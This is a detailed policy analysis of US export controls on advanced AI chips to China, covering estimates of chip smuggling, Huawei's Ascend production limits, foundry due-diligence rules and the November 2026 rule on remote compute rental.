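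Some smuggled chips have apparently reached a leading developer. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was building its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia series that the United States does not allow into China. According to the House Select Committee, a senior US official confirmed to Reuters two months later that DeepSeek was using the chips and said they were probably in Inner Mongolia.

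### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

Some restricted chips went to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and these sales are hard to classify as either licensed or smuggled. The 2023 headquarters test covered such subsidiaries, but FDD, a Washington policy institute, argues in its brief *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that it became unclear in May 2025 whether they were still covered. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences for sales to Chinese companies overseas, and when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule, it did not explain whether that requirement survived. Some American companies may have kept selling without licences for a year.

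The guidance of 31 May 2026 stopped future sales by confirming the licence requirement, but until further notice it let companies keep running chips they had already bought without a licence. FDD notes that the guidance added no new duty for sellers to check who owns a customer.

Some evidence suggests that the licence requirement had never lapsed. The H200 rule, published more than four months before the guidance, maintained a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, which makes sense only if those sales already required a licence. The gap may have been more in enforcement than in law, and its size is unknown. FDD points to a surge in chip orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, but most of that surge could have come from the region's general boom in data centres.

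### Estimates of the smuggled total

Researchers have tried to estimate how many chips are smuggled in total by combining court documents, press reports, market listings and statistical models. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), an early attempt by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. The median was about 140,000, which CNAS put at 6 to 10 percent of China's AI compute.

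CNAS (2025) relied partly on online advertising, and found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers mentioned their stock, they claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for loose cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. The report calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. But large buyers are unlikely to shop on public marketplaces, so the listings may also miss some sales.

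Smuggling probably grew in 2025. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025), relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Exporters who concealed the goods or their destination would create such a gap. But the $3.2 billion difference does not prove smuggling by itself, because countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit.

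Epoch AI's April 2026 report covers the longest period. It uses indictments and investigative reporting to document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adds an estimate of undetected chips. Its 90 percent range for the total is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is close to the documented amount, so nearly all the uncertainty is about how many more chips got through undetected.

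The report puts the documented 300,000 at roughly a quarter of what China had acquired lawfully or made at home, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those other sources. The median smuggling estimate of 660,000 is then about a third of China's total compute. The share is about a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

This is much more than the 6 to 10 percent that CNAS estimated for 2024. Part of the difference may come from growth in 2025, and part from CNAS counting chips while Epoch AI counted processing power, since one Blackwell chip has more of it than one H100. Both estimates also rest heavily on assumptions about undetected trade, so they could differ even if they covered the same year.

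### Decisive or marginal?

The same quantities are small compared with American developers' supply. The table compares them in H100-equivalents, counting one H200 as one H100 because the two have the same peak speed, although the H200's faster memory makes it more useful in practice.

| Flow | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips approved for China | December 2025 to May 2026 | about 880,000 |
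| Licensed Hopper sales to China, at $30,000 per chip | August to October 2026 | about 80,000 |
| Smuggled into China, documented | to end of 2025 | nearly 300,000 |
| Smuggled into China, median estimate | to end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom | third quarter of 2026 | 2 million |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI and covers only one family of chips, Google's TPUs, over three months. At that rate, all the smuggling up to the end of 2025 equals about one month of supply to Google and its cloud customers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since chip output grew quickly in 2026 and smuggling may have grown with it. But even Epoch AI's highest estimate for smuggling is less than three months of TPU shipments, which exclude everything Nvidia sells to American companies.

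People who consider leakage decisive compare it with China's own supply instead. The House Select Committee argues that China could not field a competitive AI industry without Western equipment, memory, rented computing power, copied model capabilities and restricted chips. CNAS concluded that smuggling was probably extensive enough to significantly undermine US efforts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. If a third of China's compute is smuggled, stopping the smuggling would matter a great deal to Chinese developers, especially because the smuggled chips include their best ones.

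Huang's testimony in December 2026 made Nvidia's long-held position untenable. In 2025 he had insisted that there was no evidence of any diversion and dismissed some reports as "tall tales", according to CyberScoop. The size of the American lead is a better argument for calling leakage marginal. Kozlowskyj cites an estimate that without any US chip exports to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing capacity as China. Smuggling seems to have increased China's compute by half, which would still leave the United States with at least 14 times as much.

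Both sides can therefore be right about the numbers; they disagree mostly about which comparison matters. If the policy aims to delay China, it helps to convert the chips into time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If China's supply grew at that rate, it would take almost six months to go from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.86 million. The range of estimates gives three to eleven months. Smuggling would save China more time if its lawful supply grows more slowly than the world's, and less if the buyers would otherwise have found lawful chips.

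Prices suggest that the supply of smuggled chips is far from unlimited. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s was selling in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources. That is over $112,000 per chip. The hypothetical developer with $3 billion a year could buy 60,000 chips at $50,000 each, but fewer than 27,000 at that price. Strong demand and a worldwide shortage of memory explain some of the increase. But if smugglers could bring in as many chips as Chinese developers wanted, competition among smugglers would have kept the price much closer to what buyers pay elsewhere.

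## Can chips made in China fill the gap?

Chinese factories fill a small part of the gap by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s. That is more processing power than the median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, but less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. A shortage of advanced memory is limiting Huawei's output this year. In the 2030s the limit is more likely to be the machines that print chips, many of which China can still buy.

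### From design to finished chip

China has plenty of AI chip designers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Turning a design into a working chip takes three more steps, each using foreign tools. A foundry prints the processor on silicon wafers, a memory maker builds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging company joins the two.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's chips. Foreign rivals print their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet machines made by ASML, but the Dutch government has kept the company from selling them to China since 2019. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a much longer wavelength, so it exposes the same layer two to four times to get finer lines. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) explains that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation needs more than 80 printing steps, and that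 SMIC has to repeat the dozen or so most critical. The repeats use up machine time and add defects. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that only about 40 percent of the chips on a wafer made this way work, compared with the usual 80 percent. SMIC's best mass-production process also fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

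HBM consists of stacked memory dies (single pieces of silicon) with copper connections running through them. It feeds data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Packaging is China's strongest step, because foreign chip companies have outsourced it to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades.

### Which tools the controls leave open

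| Step | Wholly or partly closed | Largely open |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the processor | Extreme-ultraviolet machines, the best DUV machines, most American etching and deposition tools | Older DUV machines, servicing, many components, some Japanese tools |
| Making HBM | Foreign-made HBM, tools that fill the copper connections | Japanese tools that etch the connections, older stacking machines |
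| Packaging | Few tools | Most machines for cutting, bonding and inspecting dies |

The largest opening is the older DUV machines. The Dutch government lets ASML sell one model, the NXT:1980i, to certain Chinese firms for making less advanced chips, but the machine can also produce 7-nanometre processors. Ball (2025) told Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* that Chinese firms either stockpile the machines or divert them to advanced production. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, policy researcher Nick Brown estimates that China imported about 90 immersion DUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of this type. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff.

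Washington also restricts American toolmakers more tightly than their foreign competitors. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can sell little to advanced Chinese factories, while Japan's Tokyo Electron is allowed to sell them close substitutes. Restricting only the American companies therefore mostly moves the sales to Japan. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, add that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese buyers use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. According to Ball, American and allied firms are also allowed to sell China some components, even for extreme-ultraviolet machines, which helps Chinese companies build their own tools.

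Congress may soon pass the MATCH Act, which would bar the sale of most remaining DUV machines to China and end the servicing of those already there. If allied governments did not adopt matching rules by a deadline, the United States could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. The deadline is 150 days according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and eight months according to Hindustan Times. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress has not yet passed that act.

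Packaging tools that export controls don't cover may matter more later than they do now. Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits in its Ascend chips from 2030, which would raise density without better lithography. The controls don't cover most of the bonding machines used for this. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

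### From a forecast of 200,000 chips to 1.5 million

In June 2025 Kessler, the US export control chief, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei probably made about four times that number. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

Much of the difference came from abroad. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in breach of the controls. According to Epoch AI, it bought them through the Chinese company Sophgo. Fedasiuk and Torres write that most of the 2025 chips used these dies. Kessler's figure may therefore have been closer to what SMIC could make than to what Huawei could ship.

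Huawei had stockpiled memory too. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, which gave Huawei much of the memory it needed for the next two years. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips.

Patel and colleagues expected a sharp drop in 2026, once the foreign memory ran out. They forecast that CXMT would make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is close to that, at 240,000. But Huawei found memory for well over a million others:

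| Ascend chips expected in 2026 | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, which Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The figure for smuggled memory is speculative, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. Fedasiuk and Torres imply a lower total of about 800,000 chips, because they give Huawei's 2026 target as 1.6 million dies, and the 910C and the 950 each contain two.

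Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes the plans of Huawei's main Chinese rival. Cambricon needs the same SMIC wafers and scarce HBM as Huawei, so if it meets its target, some of its chips may replace ones Huawei would otherwise have made.

### What the chips are worth

Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5. The 950 is newer but scores lower, partly because its dies are smaller. Huawei probably shrank them because SMIC, unlike TSMC, has to discard too many large dies. Huawei's 2025 output comes to roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents if the older 910B counts as half a 910C. So although the number of chips nearly doubles in 2026, their total processing power grows by only about half.

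Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, about twice as high as Epoch AI does. The difference probably comes from very low-precision arithmetic, which the 950 can do and the H100 cannot. Counting every 950 that way would raise Huawei's 2026 output to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, though it would also raise Nvidia's figure. Measured performance suggests a lower figure for Huawei. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

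Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them but uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, which is less of a problem in a country with ample electricity. Huawei announced in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each system has 384 chips, the total is more than 384,000 chips, which fits the higher production estimates and is hard to reconcile with Kessler's.

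### Memory now, lithography later

Making a chip requires all of its inputs, so the scarcest one limits output. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM to match China's whole capacity for advanced processors. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes SMIC would stop making phone chips, but it shows how much the memory controls may be limiting production. Huawei also raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and blamed scarce components, Inc. Russia reported in September 2026.

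Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, it would still make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms supplied, that share would rise to about 11 percent. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still far fewer than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

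As memory becomes less scarce, the printing machines will matter more. Brown estimates that with the DUV machines it already has, China could make at most about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035, even if it used every machine for AI and solved all its other problems. If it keeps importing machines at the rate of 2024 and 2025, and American growth slows, it could come close to parity within ten years. The case for the MATCH Act rests mainly on the difference between these two scenarios. The act would do little to reduce the number of Ascend chips in 2027, because China already has the printing capacity for them.

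### Having chips made abroad

A Chinese company could avoid SMIC's limits by sending its design to TSMC or Samsung. The controls have long required a licence for powerful AI chips made this way. But a foundry that has the design and the customer's name may still not know what the chip is for or who will get it, as Sophgo's orders showed.

The Commerce Department responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to treat any processor from a 16-nanometre or more advanced production line as a restricted AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes how this can be shown. A designer that the US government has "approved", or that counts as "authorized", can attest that the chip's performance is below the limits. Otherwise, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China, and attest that it has too few transistors to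 be a powerful AI chip. An approved packaging company can do the same. The usual limit is 30 billion transistors, according to the South Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이형두, 2026). An H100 has 80 billion.

A Chinese company could get around the transistor-count tests by setting up a subsidiary in South-East Asia, splitting a large design into pieces below the limit, and ordering the pieces from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The November 2026 rule therefore abolished both transistor tests for any designer that is in China, Russia or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. It did the same for designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers now generally need approved or authorized status. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that restricted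 AI chips from a designer with neither status now need a licence wherever they are going.

Authorized status is easier to get, but it is open only to companies from Taiwan and certain countries, mostly US allies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this excludes Israel, whose designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The status is also temporary. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), designers must apply for approval by 31 December 2026 and can then count as authorized for another 180 days.

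The rule still depends on foundries finding out who owns their customers. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get server processors and networking chips from TSMC. The rule may also have the side effect, useful to Washington, of reducing the SMIC capacity available for AI chips. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi have had their processors made at TSMC, but if they cannot get approval or licences, they may have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

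### Training and serving on Chinese chips

Serving a model, which means running it to answer users, is easier to move to Chinese chips than training, where thousands of chips must work together for weeks and a fault in one can stall the rest. Serving also divides into parts that suit different chips. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory speed, so Huawei can use the 950PR, which has slower memory. Writing the answer depends on memory speed, so Huawei puts its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the 950DT. Epoch AI finds that, at an assumed price of $20,000, the 950DT offers less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but about as much memory speed per dollar.

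The most important report of training on Chinese chips concerns GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026 by the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Hugging Face's *GLM-5* relays a Reuters report that Z.ai trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, which the company had not confirmed. The number of chips would not have been an obstacle. The model uses 40 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training usually takes six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Some 10,000 Ascend 910Cs running at 30 percent of their peak speed could do this in about five weeks, and Huawei made more than 60 times that many in 2025. The estimate leaves out experiments, failed runs and later training stages, which can use more computation than the main run.

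Software and reliability problems are harder to overcome. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. If the report about GLM-5 is right, another Chinese developer has since solved that problem, at least for a model of that size. But in September 2026, The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported that most leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training.

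DeepSeek has moved much further on serving. It adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips and plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek is also working with Huawei on programming tools for the chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Chips that only serve users still help with training, because a developer with enough Ascends for its customers could use all its smuggled or licensed Nvidia chips to build the next model.

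### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Many critics of the controls argue that they have pushed China into building what it used to buy. Brookings traces this to Huawei, which lost access to American technology after 2019 and by 2023 was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. It argues that Beijing then learned from repeated changes in US policy not to rely on American chips, even when Washington allowed their sale. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has also grown, from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. According to the same article, the MATCH Act would speed this up and cost Western toolmakers revenue that pays for their research.

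The reply is that China had chosen this goal long before the controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that an earlier national science plan had named lithography as a strategic technology. One of Brookings' own examples also supports the reply, since China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market in the early 2000s so that a Chinese network could grow, and no American export control had provoked it. But CSIS also reports that China's third state chip fund gave priority to chipmaking equipment after the controls became stricter. So the controls changed where China spent its money and how urgently, even though the goal may be old.

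Existing figures do not show how much the controls added to Chinese firms' growth. Bernstein's comparison starts only a year before the controls of October 2022, too late to show whether Chinese toolmakers were already gaining share at the same rate. A longer series would help, especially one that separates types of tool. If the controls caused the growth, Chinese firms should have gained share fastest in the tools that foreign firms may no longer sell to China, after allowing for how hard each tool is to make. CXMT's investment plans from before December 2024 would provide a similar test for memory, because the controls did not cause the present expansion of HBM if those plans already included it.

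The controls can make China try harder to produce its own chips and still leave it with fewer chips for years, because its factories lack tools and memory they could otherwise have bought. The clearest evidence on output should come in 2027, when Huawei will have used up its foreign stockpile. Epoch AI's model assumes that CXMT will reach 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year. If CXMT reaches that volume much sooner, and with good yields, the controls will have delayed China less than their supporters expect.

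## Can a developer rent the computing power it may not buy?

For years, US law stopped Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Japan and use them over a network. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that by November 2026 they were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. That is nearly twice the median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for most of this trade. The rule has a low threshold, but it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and its effect depends heavily on which licences the Commerce Department grants.

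### Why renting was lawful

Renting was lawful because a rented chip stays with its owner and does not cross a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security took this view in a January 2009 opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The headquarters test of October 2023 could have restricted renting. It required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, wherever the chips were going. But as National Law Review (2026) points out, it did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. The bureau did not enforce the test against such rentals at the time.

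In May 2025, according to Mondaq, the bureau issued a policy statement warning that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses. A supplier must investigate a red flag before going ahead with a deal, but the deal is not forbidden. A Chinese company could therefore still rent computing power to train a commercial chatbot.

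Data centre companies built close to China to meet the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced US chips, National Law Review notes. Smugglers took some of those chips on to China, but many stayed in the region and served Chinese customers.

### How much Chinese developers rented

Press reports in late 2025 described two of the best-known deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai developer, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, in Japan, which comes to $80,000 per chip. By October 2026, buyers in mainland China were paying over $112,000 for an H200, which has less than half the processing power of a B200. A lease expires while a buyer keeps the chip, and the two prices are almost a year apart, but renting was probably still much cheaper for the same amount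 of work.

Later deals were larger. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and Batam, in Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the rented total. The bureau returned those applications without a decision.

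ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute. The share rises to a third among chips in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk calls these modelled figures illustrative, and in April it had estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of the total. In October, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expected the share to reach about a third by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The estimates differ less than they seem to, since they refer to different dates and the 2027 forecast assumed that renting would continue to grow.

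The trade is also concentrated, with three sites in Johor holding about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. US officials could check most of the known rented capacity by visiting those sites, whereas smuggled chips may be scattered among hundreds of buyers.

### How the November rule works

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. Such a disagreement could affect how the rule is applied, because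 the bureau still decides on the licences.

The rule puts duties on the companies that supply or hold the chips. For example, a server maker that wants to sell Nvidia systems to a data centre in Japan needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The countries are those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, as well as Macau. The headquarters test applies here too, so a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary is covered.

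The server maker therefore has to find out who rents from its customer. It must obtain information about the data centre's own checks, including whether anyone from the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. The rule's preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, extends the requirement to tenants from elsewhere that train or help train models for a Chinese company, or provide models to one. A Singaporean start-up could bring a data centre under the rule by having Chinese customers.

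"Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. If the data centre's operator will not or cannot answer the server maker's questions, the law presumes that the maker knows of a forbidden use unless the maker can resolve the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, an exporter would face less legal risk if it did not ask.

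An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a tenant's chips between buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads over a network as a single whole. The rule also applies to US-controlled chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value, and to American-run data centres abroad, such as Oracle's site in Batam.

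The duty continues after the sale. If the Japanese data centre later takes on a large Chinese tenant, the rule treats this as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. The bureau will judge applications case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, has not said which factors it will weigh. The bureau expects only about a hundred more applications a year.

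Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. An operator that already has all the chips it needs may therefore not know whether keeping its Chinese tenant would be illegal or would only put future purchases at risk.

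### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre passes the threshold when it provides 758 of them. National Law Review calculates that the same limit is 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s. The threshold is less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence. If all the chips have the same TPP as the B200, INF Tech's in Indonesia would total about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's in Japan 45 times.

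Because TPP counts the bit length of each operation, dividing 12 million by 16 gives the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Chips in a training run average well below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 percent of peak, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days.

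The table compares this with the main training runs of five models. The first four figures come from applying the rule of six operations per parameter per token to the developers' published numbers, and the last is an Epoch AI estimate.

| Model | Released | Operations | Time needed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
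| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 2026 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | over 50 years |

A developer that stays just below the threshold could thus repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, or about half that with 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the run. That model surprised many people in the United States when it came out. But the developer could not come close to a run on the scale of Grok 4, and the largest runs have probably grown since. The table leaves out failed runs and experiments, which would take up much of such a small cluster's time.

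The threshold strictly limits training new frontier models from scratch, but a developer can still do useful work on rented chips. A few hundred H100s are enough to adapt an existing model, test ideas on a small scale or serve a modest number of users.

### Five countries and the Emirates

The rule now also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The bureau chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted. It will consider how good each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

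Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Johor and Batam. They still cannot serve large Chinese tenants freely, because the 12 million TPP limit applies.

Legal 500 reports that the bureau is also pursuing penalties for countries and companies that evade the rule, including import restrictions and a worse status under the export regulations. Such threats may influence Malaysia more than a licence requirement would, because the data centres bring it investment and it has little reason of its own to check who rents them.

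The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. In July 2026 the bureau moved it into a more favourable group but kept a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions for approved recipients. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, these are government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and any local companies the bureau approves. The Emirati AI group G42 and its cloud company Core42 have approval for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. The November rule keeps this arrangement. An approved company can import chips without getting a licence for each shipment, but the worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers applies in the Emirates too.

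### Was it already illegal?

The preamble to the new rule states that the 2023 requirement for chips "for an entity" based in China had always covered more than sales to that entity. On this reading, a chip was "for" a Chinese company if the company bought the chip through someone else or was the main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 percent of the total compute. Companies that thought renting was lawful may therefore have broken the requirement, and the bureau writes that any that did should report themselves.

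Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deals contestable. The companies can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and to the years in which the bureau watched the trade grow. But the 2009 opinion dealt with the service of providing computing power, while the 2023 requirement deals with shipping the chips. A data centre that ordered thousands of chips for a single Chinese tenant was arguably buying them for that tenant, even if renting them out was not an export.

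The older 50 percent test and the new threshold catch different deals. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a Chinese tenant could use 49,000 of them without triggering the 50 percent test, but only 757 without exceeding the new threshold. A Chinese company that rents most of a site with 500 H100s stays below the new threshold but would still trigger the 50 percent test, which, as the preamble explains it, has no minimum size. Operators therefore cannot treat every deal under the new threshold of 12 million TPP as safe.

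Nvidia seems to have been preparing for this reading. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that earlier in November the company told data centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese customers. That share would have kept most sites within the older requirement, but it would leave a large site far short of the new one.

### What the rule leaves open

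The largest gap is in the United States itself. The rule licenses exports, and a chip in Virginia has not been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent it. The United States also has the capacity to host Chinese developers. ChinaTalk cites a forecast, made before the rule, that Chinese cloud companies would be leasing nearly 4 gigawatts of data centres overseas by 2029, while the United States was expected to have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If much of the displaced demand moved to America, the rule would change where Chinese developers train but do little to slow them. American operators may be unwilling to host them, though. In early November, before any rule required it to, Oracle dropped a deal in response to US officials' concerns. Tencent would reportedly have leased 100,000 chips for five years under that deal. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify how the rule applies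 to American sites.

Recommender systems have their own exemption: a data centre needs no licence for compute that a Chinese customer uses only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, as a shopping site or a video app does. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made. A system that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify. But the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and an outside supplier would struggle to tell which the customer is doing. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and is probably the main tenant in Johor, so a generous reading of the exemption could cover much of the capacity the rule is meant to control. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the exemption might become a very large loophole.

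The rule and its preamble differ on data centres that already serve recommender systems. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that, according to the preamble, these data centres may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. The rule itself exempts them without a time limit. If the bureau follows the preamble, the exemption will be worth much less to ByteDance.

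Renting below the threshold offers only a limited way around the controls. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a developer could rent 757 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. But replacing the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies now rent would take nearly 1,600 such sites. If the developer joined several sites for one training run, those sites would probably count as linked. Scattered clusters are better suited to serving users and running separate experiments.

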